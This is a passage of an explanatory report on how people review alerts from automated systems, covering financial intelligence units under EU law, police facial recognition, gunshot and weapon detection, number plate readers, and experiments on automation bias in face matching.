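The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards against money laundering, encourages FIUs to use analytical software, but its interpretive note to Recommendation 29 says such tools cannot fully replace human judgement. The note also calls for staff with appropriate skills but leaves countries to decide what these are, so an FIU could satisfy the wording without testing whether its analysts can spot an incorrect match.

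FIU-the Netherlands reports that the Egmont Group, an association of 181 FIUs, recently turned its conditions for FIU independence into a formal standard for all members. Independence helps analysts resist pressure to pursue or drop a case, but it does not improve their analytical skills.

Mistakes by analysts at the Dutch FIU will soon matter more. Directive (EU) 2024/1640, which member states must apply from July 2027, will give the unit powers to monitor accounts and suspend transactions. Dutch law brought the suspension power forward to July 2026. An analyst who misreads a report can then stop someone's payment before any investigator has looked at the case.

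German law lets the FIU train staff on personal data from its files when it cannot anonymise the data. The law professor Kipker criticised the breadth of such powers in a submission to the Bundestag. Real reports are probably the best training material, but the people in them usually don't know a report exists, so they cannot object.

### Recital 59 and three kinds of FIU

The EU AI Act's oversight duty applies to an FIU's software only if that software is on the high-risk list, which includes systems that law enforcement authorities use to profile people. According to Recital 59, systems "specifically intended to be used for administrative proceedings" by tax and customs authorities "should not be classified as high-risk AI systems used by law enforcement authorities". The same applies to systems for FIUs "carrying out administrative tasks" when they analyse information under EU anti-money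 laundering law. A recital helps courts interpret the Act but cannot override its articles.

Who reviews reports depends partly on where a country places its FIU. An administrative unit belongs to a ministry or agency that does not prosecute crime. A police unit is part of a police force, and a hybrid unit combines features of both, for example by employing police officers in an administrative agency.

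Germany's FIU fits the recital well. In a Bundestag transcript, a speaker calls it a purely administrative authority and compares the reports it receives to notifications under trade law rather than criminal complaints. Software that ranks those reports should therefore fall outside the high-risk category. A draft law from the finance ministry, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für mehr Gerechtigkeit durch die Stärkung der Zollverwaltung* (2026), would set up customs units to investigate complex money laundering and link them closely with the FIU. The classification could become less clear if both used the same software, because it would no longer be intended specifically for administrative work.

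Austria's FIU is part of the federal criminal police, the Bundeskriminalamt (2025). Whether a tool that only ranks banks' reports is exempt there could depend on the tool's task or on the institution using it. On the first reading, the tool is as administrative in Austria as in Germany; on the second, it could be high-risk in Austria and exempt in Germany. The recital's wording, "carrying out administrative tasks", favours the first reading, which also avoids making people's protection depend on where a country places its FIU. But a police unit may do other work too. Sweden's Finanspolisen has a wider role against the criminal economy in addition to its FIU function, and a tool that served both roles would be hard to call administrative.

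Suppose an FIU gives the café owner a risk score based on his payments, age and business contacts. This is profiling, its purpose is to detect crime, and the result may go to the police, so there is a good argument that the tool belongs on the list. Yet the recital makes no exception for profiling, and the rule that a profiling system is always high-risk applies only to systems already on the list. For an administrative unit, the wording therefore seems to favour exemption, even though this tool is more intrusive than one that sorts reports by amount. The Act's separate ban on predicting crime solely from a person's profile would still apply.

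German law tries to separate the two kinds of tool by allowing the FIU to assess whether an asset is connected with crime but forbidding systems that independently judge how dangerous a person is. In practice, a score that formally belongs to a report could still depend heavily on who the customer is, because the permitted data include sex, place of birth, marital status and nationality.

The recital matters only if the software is AI. Trela (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in financial security*, treats purely rule-based engines as ordinary automation. The German government's bill in one sentence describes the FIU's risk analysis as deterministically programmed, but elsewhere says that it may also use self-learning systems.

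### Whether the EU's two regimes fit together

The legal scholar Brewczyńska (2026) argues in *Combatting financial crime with AI* that the drafters of the AI Act and the new anti-money laundering rules appear to have coordinated very little. She finds inconsistencies in what counts as an AI system, how to determine its risks, and the terms for human oversight. In her view, these inconsistencies may reduce the scope and availability of the AI Act's human rights protections.

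The legal texts give her argument some support. The anti-money laundering regulation requires "meaningful human intervention" in certain decisions about bank customers and "adequate human oversight" of AI output that banks share with each other, while the AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system. A bank that meets one of these requirements cannot be sure that it meets the others. The regulation's rule on human intervention covers banks and other obliged entities rather than FIUs, and recital 59 of the AI Act suggests that much of the FIUs' own software falls outside that Act's oversight duty.

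"Intervention" and "oversight" are arguably separate terms because they cover different things. Intervention means that a person takes part in a particular decision, such as closing an account, while oversight means that people can monitor a system and stop it. If one term covered both, a bank might be able to claim that a monthly check of its software amounted to reviewing each customer's case. Protection can also come from laws other than the AI Act. Data protection law limits solely automated decisions, and national law can add rules written for FIUs, as Germany's does.

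This addresses the complaint about terminology better than the one about gaps in protection. Germany adopted its rules on automated analysis after a February 2023 Constitutional Court ruling on the subject, and another member state may have nothing comparable. Limits on solely automated decisions also help little when software leaves a report unread, because those harmed are the victims of a crime that nobody investigates. Trela recommends that AMLA issue guidance to align the two regimes, including on oversight and documentation. The most useful addition for FIUs would be a duty to read a random sample of the reports their software sets aside and publish how many deserved a referral. Publishing that figure would reveal nothing about the filter's criteria.

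## Who reviews police alerts

The first person to review a police alert may be an officer on the street, someone in a control room, or an employee of the company that sold the software. A suspicious transaction report can wait in an FIU's database for months, but a police alert often reaches an officer while the person it concerns is still in view. A mistake can lead officers to handcuff someone or draw their guns.

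| Tool | Who sees the alert first | Time to review | What the reviewer may do | What should come before force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition | System operator and engagement officer | Until the person walks away | Dismiss the match or approach the person | A legal ground to detain or arrest |
| Retrospective face search | Trained examiner or investigator | Hours or days | Reject the candidates or pass on a lead | Evidence other than the face match |
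| Gunshot detection | Vendor's employee | About a minute | Dismiss the sound or alert the police | Officers' own observations at the scene |
| Weapon detection | Staff of the vendor or the site | Seconds | Cancel the alert or pass it on | A check of the image and of whether anyone has cancelled the alert |
| Number plate reader | Patrol officer or control room | Seconds to minutes | Ignore the alert or stop the vehicle | A check of the plate, the vehicle and the list |

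### Live facial recognition

In England and Wales, a senior officer must authorise live facial recognition before the cameras go on. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition* guidance sets the minimum rank at superintendent, or inspector in urgent cases. Forces should also work out beforehand how they will staff the response to alerts.

The College of Policing tells the engagement officer and operator who compare the two images to consider anything that could have misled the software, such as a head covering, a downward glance or glare. It sets no minimum time for the comparison. If they decide the faces differ, nobody needs to approach the passer-by.

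If the faces seem to match, the officer may approach the person, but the alert gives the officer no new powers. To arrest someone, an officer normally needs a warrant or reasonable grounds to suspect an offence, and may use only reasonable force. According to the College's guidance, police usually cannot make people remove clothing just because they are passing a camera, so officers may have to judge whether a partly covered face matches.

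The Court of Appeal considered the value of this check in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed that police cameras had captured his face at least twice. According to *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026), he won on three grounds, including that the force's rules did not sufficiently limit its interference with privacy and that the force had not done enough to guard against racial or gender bias.

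The lower court had been reassured about bias because an officer checked each match. The Court of Appeal did not think this was enough, because people also make mistakes, particularly when they identify faces. The College now tells forces that their equality duty covers the officer's role as well as the software, and that they cannot delegate this duty. A force therefore needs to know whether its officers, as well as its algorithm, make more mistakes with some groups of people.

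### What the Met's figures say about its reviewers

According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), its latest annual report as of November 2026, deployments between September 2024 and September 2025 led to 962 arrests. The Met had 10 false alerts in the same period. If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, there were at least 962 correct alerts, so precision was about 99% or higher. This estimate leaves out any alerts that officers never resolved because the person had gone.

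Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that a British Transport Police pilot scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones. The false alert rate was close to the Met's one in 300,000, but precision was zero. One alert is too few for a reliable estimate.

A Met officer who handled 100 alerts would expect about one to be false, whereas nearly all of a bank analyst's alerts are false. Most officers will therefore get little practice at spotting errors, and the force will learn little about which officers can spot them. The College also tells forces to delete false alerts within 31 days, so an auditor has only a few weeks to compare the images that the software or the officer wrongly matched.

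The BBC reported that eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The Met said that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant, but significance depends on what share of false alerts would involve Black people if there were no bias. If that share were 40%, eight or more out of ten would occur by chance about 1.2% of the time. If it were 50%, this would happen about 5.5% of the time. The expected share depends on who walks past and who is on the watchlist, since the software is more likely to confuse people who look alike. Ten cases are too few to establish bias or rule it out.

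### The Thompson case

In February 2024, a camera near London Bridge misidentified Shaun Thompson as his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped him and asked him to prove his identity. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him, according to the press summary of the High Court case *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026).

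Accounts differ on whether Thompson's identity documents were enough to end the stop. Ball writes that it lasted 30 minutes and that photographs of Thompson's passport on his phone satisfied the officers. In Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today's judgment on the Met police's use of live facial recognition*, Thompson says that his bank cards and passport did not convince them.

Brothers are hard to tell apart by sight, and a second officer looking at the same images could easily have made the same mistake. Identity documents were better evidence because officers could compare the name and date of birth with the watchlist entry. Officers should decide before a stop what would persuade them that the alert is wrong. Otherwise the person has to disprove the match without knowing what the police will accept.

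Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy the Met adopted in September 2024. They argued that it left officers too much discretion over where, why and against whom to use the cameras. The High Court dismissed the claim in April 2026, finding that the rules on locations, watchlists and authorisation limited that discretion enough.

The judgment does not establish what counts as an adequate check of an alert, because the claimants did not ask the court to decide that. The policy they challenged also postdated Thompson's stop. Page (2026) notes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the claim's narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The Met separately paid Thompson a settlement, according to Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn’t over*, and he said he would appeal the judgment.

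### Planned legislation and handheld searches

The government wants legislation to govern police use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced plans for a statutory code of practice and an independent watchdog, which could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. Police could use the technology only where they believed wanted people might be present, and independent testers would have to check it for bias.

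The announcement proposes no similar test for the officers who check the matches. Participants in the government's public dialogue asked for specialised training in handling misidentifications, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The new code could set a standard for reviewers, but much of the detail is missing. Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail* reports that the commissioner, William Webster, has asked which safeguards will go into the legislation and which into the code, and whether the watchdog will have enough resources.

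The Met has begun testing handheld facial recognition, in which an officer photographs someone and searches for a match. Big Brother Watch (2026) says 100 officers are involved. The Metropolitan Police says the six-month trial is for trained users in frontline policing and custody.

When an officer uses a handheld device, the person is already present, so the officer can ask questions and look at documents before relying on the match. But the officer who decided to run the search may also be the only one to judge the result. The College's guidance on live facial recognition does not cover these searches.

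### Retrospective face search

Police use a retrospective search when they have a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera. A reviewer can reject all the possible matches or pass one to detectives as a lead, and usually doesn't have to decide within minutes. Even so, the best-known wrongful arrests after face matches in the United States began with this kind of search.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours over the theft of watches from a shop in 2018. A search using a blurry image from the shop's video had returned an old driving licence photograph of him. A security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person then picked him out of six photographs.

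Everyone who reviewed the match was judging whether Williams looked like the thief. Detectives could have tested the match without relying on his face by checking where he was at the time of the theft.

Williams sued, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its procedures. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, set out the main terms:

- **Corroboration:** police may not arrest someone solely on the basis of a face search, or of a photo lineup that directly follows one. They also need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime before they hold such a lineup.
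- **Training:** the department must train its police in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- **Audit:** the department must review every case since 2017 in which it used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant. It must tell prosecutors if it finds an arrest without independent evidence.

The restriction on lineups matters because the software selects people who look like the culprit. Suppose police think there is a 50% chance that their suspect is guilty. A witness would pick him 70% of the time if he is guilty, and 10% of the time if he is innocent and has no special resemblance to the culprit. If the witness picks him, the probability that he is guilty rises to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or about 88%. But if the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, it rises only to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5), or about 58%, so the lineup adds little to the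 software's match.

The audit can reveal arrests that police made on weak evidence, but not how often reviewers rejected the right person, because those searches did not lead to warrants.

Detroit police had made a similar mistake before the settlement. In February 2023, they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking, although nobody had described the suspect as pregnant. A face search had returned a 2015 police photograph of her, and the victim had then picked her from a photo lineup. The 2024 terms would have required police to have independent evidence before showing the victim that lineup.

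The settlement does not bind other forces. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after a face search and a photo lineup. The New York Times reported that the victim had described a man about eight inches shorter, and that phone data placed Williams miles away. He spent more than two days in jail before prosecutors dropped the case. A reviewer could have found a serious problem with the match by comparing Williams's height with the description.

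Such cases do not show how often face searches lead to wrongful arrests, since many may never become public. But The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a face match without other evidence connecting them to the crime.

According to Biometric Update, Merseyside Police have avoided deploying facial recognition because of concern about some 300,000 custody photographs overdue for deletion. A reviewer could correctly confirm that two pictures show the same person without knowing that the police should no longer hold one of them.

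### Gunshot detection

ShotSpotter is the best-known gunshot detection system in the United States. When its microphones around a neighbourhood pick up a bang, software estimates the location from when the sound reached each one. The first human reviewer, an employee of the vendor SoundThinking, then listens to the recording, studies the sound wave and decides whether to alert the police. The company aims to complete this within about a minute.

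The vendor's reviewer can dismiss a sound that the software classified as a gunshot, but cannot see the street or identify who made the noise. Officers carry out another review at the scene, where they look for victims, witnesses and spent cartridges, but the alert does not identify a suspect.

Independent audits have found that police confirm a small share of these alerts. Chicago's Office of Inspector General reported in 2021 that the vendor had confirmed 50,176 alerts as probable gunshots over 17 months. Police found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 of them, or 9.1%.

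New York City's Comptroller published a more detailed breakdown in 2024. In June 2023, police responded to 940 alerts:

| What officers found | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded | 47 | 5% |
| Could not confirm either way | 771 | 82% |

On these figures, the precision of the alerts could be from 13% to 95%, depending on how many of the unconfirmed ones were real. Revolvers don't eject their spent casings, and shooters can pick up the casings that other guns eject, so a lack of evidence does not prove that the reviewer was wrong. SoundThinking has claimed 97% accuracy, but that figure depends on police to report errors, and officers who find nothing often cannot tell whether the alert was wrong.

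A better test would be to play reviewers recordings of known gunshots, fireworks and car exhausts and count their mistakes. This would measure the reviewers' judgement without relying on the evidence officers happen to find afterwards.

The uncertainty matters most when officers meet someone near the reported location. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld a stop that followed a ShotSpotter alert, because police also had emergency calls and had seen a car leaving the scene. The judges doubted that one alert alone would have justified the stop. Chicago's inspector general found that some officers had cited the frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching people. If many of those alerts were false, officers would be stopping or searching people partly because of errors that had nothing to do with them.

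A loud noise can also make officers expect an armed suspect. In January 2024, a Chicago officer responding to a ShotSpotter alert shot at, but missed, a boy who had been setting off fireworks. Before using force, the officer needed to find out what the boy was doing, which the vendor's reviewer could not have known from a recording.

### Weapon detection: the Baltimore County incident

On 20 October 2025, armed police handcuffed a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after software mistook his crisp packet for a gun. The school's account and statements from Omnilert, the software's vendor, give the following sequence:

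1. Omnilert's software, which analyses images from the school's cameras, flagged Taki Allen as possibly holding a gun.
2. Omnilert's own reviewers looked at the image, thought it resembled a gun, and forwarded it to the school district's safety team.
3. The safety team reviewed the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it.
4. The principal, who had also received the alert, did not realise that the team had cancelled it. She contacted the police officer assigned to the school.
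5. The school officer asked the local police precinct for support.
6. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed Allen and searched him. They found no weapon.

The district's safety team corrected the vendor's reviewers' mistake by cancelling the alert. This did not protect Allen because the principal had received the original alert and did not know it had been cancelled. She passed her concern to the police by a separate route, so officers responded to a report of a possible gun that the district had already ruled out.

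The value of a review therefore depends on communication as well as accuracy. If reviewers reject 90% of false alerts and the people responding receive 80% of those rejections in time, the review prevents 72% (0.9 × 0.8) of responses to false alerts. Rejecting every false alert would raise this to 80%, while delivering every rejection in time would raise it to 90%.

The district could have withheld the alert from the principal until the safety team had finished reviewing it. A person would then have reviewed the alert before anyone called the police, but people could die during the delay if the gun were real. Sending the alert to everyone at once avoids the delay, but every recipient must then also receive any cancellation, and anyone calling the police should first check the alert's current status.

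The precinct could also have caught the error. A dispatcher with access to both the image and the safety team's decision could have told the officers that the district had found no weapon. Schools buy such systems to direct the police to real threats, and the process as a whole failed to do that. Omnilert said that its process had worked as intended, which may be a fair description of how quickly it passed on the image.

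### Number plate readers

A plate reader in a patrol car sends its alert directly to the officers inside, while fixed cameras often send theirs to a control room. Reviewers can compare the photograph with the software's reading in seconds, but a proper review also has to check that the list entry is current and describes the same vehicle. Even a correct alert about a stolen car does not prove that the driver stole it.

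In San Francisco in 2009, an automated plate reader misread one digit of Denise Green's number plate and matched it to a stolen plate. The officers in the camera car could not see her plate clearly and radioed the details to colleagues. A sergeant then stopped her without reading the full plate. The stolen plate belonged to a grey lorry, and Green was driving a dark red Lexus. Officers pointed guns at her, made her kneel and handcuffed her.

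In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a jury could find the officers had violated Green's rights. The first officers had left it to whoever made the stop to verify the license plate, but the sergeant who made the stop apparently assumed they had already done so. A rule that "an officer" must verify the plate would allow the same mistake, so the rule has to specify which officer.

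Even an officer who reads the plate correctly may confirm a false alert. In Aurora, Colorado, in August 2020, officers held Brittney Gilliam and four girls at gunpoint and handcuffed some of them on the ground. Her plate had the same number as that of a stolen motorcycle registered in Montana. An officer who checked the state or the type of vehicle as well as the number would have rejected the alert.

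### Where responsibility falls

Vendor reviewers gain experience from many customers' alerts and can dismiss obvious errors before police see them. But they know little about the local situation and may never learn what officers found. The vendor is responsible for the quality of its reviewers' work, normally under its contract with the police or school. A person wrongly stopped is not a party to that contract and will usually seek redress from the police. The customer should therefore require the vendor to keep the recordings or images, disclose its error rates and take part in independent tests.

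A control room can combine the alert with other information, such as an emergency call or an updated watchlist. The organisation that runs the control room is responsible for getting the result to everyone who might act on the alert. In Baltimore County, the school district ran the safety team and employed the principal, so it had authority over both sides of the failed communication. It remained responsible for that communication despite the vendor's earlier mistake.

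Field officers can use evidence that nobody else has, such as the person's height, documents and behaviour. But they also have the least time and may be in danger, so it is unrealistic to expect them to redo the whole review. In England and Wales, the officer must be able to justify an arrest or use of force, and the chief constable can be liable if it was unlawful. American officers must also have legal grounds for a stop, though immunity rules can prevent a person from recovering damages from them.

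The force is still responsible for giving those officers a workable procedure. It should decide who verifies the alert, include that person's conclusion in the request for help, and tell officers which facts are unverified. An officer who hears "possible gun, image not checked" has reason to approach differently from one who hears only "man with a gun".

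## What automation bias is, and how it affects face identification

Reviewers sometimes accept a wrong alert because the evidence is hard to judge, as when a camera matched Shaun Thompson to his brother. They may also accept one because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output, or the absence of one, instead of examining the evidence themselves. An officer who would normally say that two photographs show different people may say they show the same person once software has matched them.

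### Two kinds of error

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, such as when an officer stops a passer-by because of a wrong face match, and errors of omission, such as when an officer overlooks a wanted man on video because no alert appeared. Most rules on human review guard only against errors of commission, since the review begins only after an alert.

Complacency is a related problem, but it concerns attention rather than judgement. An operator who stops watching the video is complacent even if nobody on the watchlist walks past. Automation bias can affect even a reviewer who studies both photographs carefully.

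Confirmation bias is broader than automation bias. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe it as an inclination to favour information that fits what one already believes, and that belief can come from a colleague's hunch or a suspect's criminal record as easily as from software. The two biases can also reinforce each other, because an alert may create a belief that the reviewer then looks for evidence to support. In one of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, people who researched a language model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Extra time to investigate will therefore not always correct a false first impression.

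Following an accurate system is often sensible. A reviewer who is right 80 times in 100 will make fewer mistakes by copying software that is right 99 times in 100. The high rate of agreement with the Spanish VioGén tool could therefore reflect either automation bias or justified trust. To distinguish the two, researchers also need to know how reviewers judge the same cases without the software.

### Ability and willingness to say yes

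A reviewer may confirm more false matches because she has become worse at comparing faces, or because she now needs less resemblance before she says yes. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, measures the two separately. It uses the hit rate (the share of true matches the reviewer confirms) and the false alarm rate (the share of false matches she confirms):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

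c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes about 0.84. Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well the reviewer tells true matches from false ones, and a reviewer who guesses scores 0. The response criterion, c, measures how much resemblance the reviewer requires before answering "yes". It is 0 if she favours neither answer, and negative if she leans towards "yes".

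Suppose a reviewer who sees only two photographs has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%. Her d′ is about 1.68 and her criterion is 0. When the screen also displays the word "match", her hit rate rises to 90% and her false alarm rate to 35%. Her d′ is then about 1.67 and her criterion about −0.45. The label barely changes her ability to tell faces apart, but it makes her more willing to say that two photographs show the same person.

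Whether this change does harm depends on how many of the alerts are correct. The table applies her rates to 1,000 alerts.

| Correct alerts | Her mistakes without the label | Her mistakes with the label |
|---|---|---|
| 200 of 1,000 | 40 missed + 160 wrongly confirmed = 200 | 20 missed + 280 wrongly confirmed = 300 |
| 800 of 1,000 | 160 missed + 40 wrongly confirmed = 200 | 80 missed + 70 wrongly confirmed = 150 |

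At these rates, the label reduces her total mistakes if more than 60% of the alerts are correct, and increases them if fewer are. A shift in criterion can therefore be rational, but it becomes a problem when the software is less reliable than the reviewer assumes, or when a wrong confirmation does much more damage than a missed match. Even in the second row of the table, the label nearly doubles the number of innocent people she confirms as matches.

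### Experiments with "same" and "different" labels

With passport gates in mind, Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, tested how labels affect people who compare faces. In each of three experiments, 30 students judged 210 pairs of photographs, 195 of which showed the same person. A label next to each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were correct, 20% were wrong and 20% were unresolved.

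In the first experiment, the students were told to ignore the labels. In the second, they knew that some labels were wrong and were told to check each pair carefully. To build trust, the third experiment gave students feedback on every answer at the start and showed them no wrong labels until the final third of the task.

| Experiment | Accuracy on same-person pairs | Accuracy on different-person pairs |
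|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | 81% with a correct label, 72% with a wrong one | 69% with a correct label, 61% with a wrong one |
| Check each pair | 85% with a correct label, 66% with a wrong one | 70% with a correct label, 48% with a wrong one |
| Check each pair, after trust has built up | 25 points lower with a wrong label | 39 points lower with a wrong label |

The students could not fully ignore the labels even when they tried. The largest drop, 39 points, is also the least certain. It is based on 30 judgements, because each student in the third experiment saw only one different-person pair wrongly labelled "same". Still, the third experiment is closest to real work, where a reviewer may see a long run of correct matches before a wrong one.

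Fysh and Bindemann suggested that the labels might have drawn attention away from the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this with signal detection measures. They asked 376 paid volunteers to rate difficult pairs on a seven-point scale, from certain that the faces belonged to different people to certain that they belonged to the same person. They excluded volunteers who failed a check with celebrity faces, which left 343 for analysis. One group saw no labels, a second believed that a computer had labelled the pairs, and a third believed that a person had.

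| Label | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The criterion differed clearly between the two labels, while the margins of error for d′, the measure of sensitivity, overlapped. If the labels had distracted people, sensitivity should have fallen. It was somewhat lower under the "same" label, so the experiment doesn't rule out a small loss of ability, but a measure that used the whole rating scale showed almost no difference.

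The options open to a police force or bank depend on why labels influence reviewers. If labels distracted reviewers, a manager could help by giving them more time or a simpler screen. But if labels change how much resemblance a reviewer requires, she may look just as carefully and still confirm too many false matches. The more direct remedy is then to have her judge the faces before she sees the label, as in the radiology departments mentioned earlier.

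Half of the volunteers who saw labels saw a given pair labelled "same", and the rest saw it labelled "different", so the labels contained no useful information. Any shift towards them was unwarranted, although the volunteers could reasonably have expected the labels to be better than chance. The labels had nearly the same effect whether they supposedly came from a computer or a person, even though more volunteers distrusted other people's judgement (18%) than a computer's (8%). The effect of labels attributed to a person supports the case for hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second.

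An algorithm's answer influences people more when faces are harder to compare. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) reports this effect for masked faces. Blurred security footage might have a similar effect, since it also makes faces harder to compare.

In these experiments, people saw both kinds of label. A police officer who reviews alerts sees only pairs that the software has matched, so every alert works like a "same" label. The officer's criterion can then move only towards confirming the match.

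### Choosing from a list of lookalikes

In a retrospective search, the software returns a list of possible matches instead of a single pair. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested Australian passport staff on lists like those they used at work to detect people applying under a false name. Each list showed the eight faces the software found most similar to an applicant's photograph, out of more than a million passport holders. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the applicant or decide that the applicant was absent.

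The 24 review staff, who checked about 60 such lists a day, were right 48.1% of the time. An untrained comparison group of 48 students and members of the public scored 47.6%. Seven specialist facial examiners, who carry out detailed comparisons in suspected fraud cases, scored 69.1%. The applicant was absent from half of the lists, so answering "absent" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the review staff, but would have missed every fraud.

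Years of employment made no measurable difference to the scores. (Super-recognisers, people with exceptional natural ability, scored 76% on this kind of test in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*.) Earlier, *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) compared passport officers with students on tasks without software. The officers were no better than the students and accepted 14% of fraudulent photographs when the person was standing in front of them.

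The lists were harder partly because the software searched a huge database for people who resembled the applicant. A larger database is more likely to include the right person, but it also contains more convincing lookalikes. The experiment showed that a reviewer's mistakes can waste a good search. In tests from that period, the same software placed the right person among its top eight candidates about 90% of the time. Current software is much more accurate, but people still have to compare the faces it returns. The experiment did not measure automation bias, because nobody judged the same faces without the software's selection.

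Both kinds of error can occur together when the software leaves the culprit off its list. Every face on the list then belongs to an innocent person, and a reviewer who trusts the list may pick the closest match. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) gave 149 people recruited online a photograph of a robbery suspect and photographs of three lookalikes who were presumably innocent. In one task, 110 of the 149 chose a lookalike as the robber.

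In that task, the researchers randomly gave the lookalikes confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as the most similar to the suspect (4.2 out of 7, against 3.2 for the face with the lowest), but they were no more likely to choose it. In a second task, each lookalike came with a random piece of background information instead of a score, and participants most often chose the man who had supposedly committed similar crimes. This is an effect of context rather than automation, and here it influenced the final choice more than the software's score did. However, 86% of participants failed the attention check that the researchers had planned to use to exclude people, so some may have barely noticed the scores.

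Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, also found little effect from scores. They reproduced the screen of the Italian police's search system, which returns 50 candidates with a similarity percentage for each. The 180 participants memorised a face for five seconds and then looked for it in the list. Showing the percentages made no significant difference to accuracy, and neither did telling participants to ignore them. With only 20 people in each version of the test, the study could have missed a moderate effect. One researcher worked for the Italian forensic police, but the participants were untrained.

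A verdict such as "same person" may therefore influence reviewers more than a number does, though none of these experiments compared the two on the same faces. The order of search results also matters, at least for fingerprints. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers secretly shuffled the results of a fingerprint search before giving them to professional examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was. This is some of the best evidence that the bias affects professionals as well as students, and a reason to question the Met's use of ranked lists in retrospective searches.

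### The London trials of 2018 and 2019

The best-known field study of police reviewers is Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray's independent 2019 report on the Metropolitan Police's trials of live facial recognition. The two University of Essex researchers observed six trials, from the control room and on the street, and followed each alert to its outcome.

The software produced 42 alerts that the researchers could analyse. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and accepted 26. Of the 26 people these alerts flagged, officers lost four in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that eight of those 22 matches were correct and 14 were wrong, so even after human review, precision was only 36%.

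These figures also give a rough measure of the reviewers' accuracy. If all 16 rejections were right, and the four people lost in the crowd are left out, there were 30 false alerts, and officers accepted 14 of them (47%). If any of the 16 people they rejected were on the watchlist, there were fewer false alerts and officers accepted a larger share of them. On the first assumption, the review prevented about half of the mistaken stops and raised precision from 21% to 36%. That is a real benefit, but much smaller than one would expect from a reliable check.

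The study does not establish how much automation bias contributed to officers accepting false matches. Fussey and Murray described a presumption that officers would intervene when the software produced a match, which is consistent with officers accepting a weaker resemblance after an alert. But nobody asked the same officers to compare the same faces without an alert. They may have accepted false matches because the faces were very similar, because the images were poor, or because they expected to settle the person's identity in a brief stop and so had less reason to be strict about the photographs.

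Wrongful arrests like those in Detroit are another kind of field evidence. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) counts at least seven that followed police face searches, and notes that investigators frequently failed to check alibis or collect key evidence. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) cites a media investigation that found some officers had called an unverified result a "100% match". These cases show that police sometimes treat a lead as proof, but they don't show how often this happens.

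In laboratory experiments, researchers know whether each pair of faces matches and can assign labels at random, so they can be fairly confident that the labels caused any change in people's judgments. But most participants were students or people recruited online, who faced no consequences for a mistake and could not ask the person in the photograph for identification. Many of the labels were also wrong far more often than a modern system would be. The experiments therefore show that labels influence people who compare faces, but the size of the effect among working police officers remains uncertain. A police force could measure it by having its officers judge known false matches, some with an alert and some without.

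### When the software is better than the reviewer

Face recognition has become much more accurate since the London trials. The Met's recent figures, described in the previous section, imply that about 99% of its alerts are correct. The reviewer may be less accurate than the system she checks, so the benefit of her review is no longer obvious.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) studied this situation with 129 members of the public. Participants saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds and gave an answer. They then saw a simulated recognition system's answer and could change their own. They knew the system was right on 92.3% of pairs.

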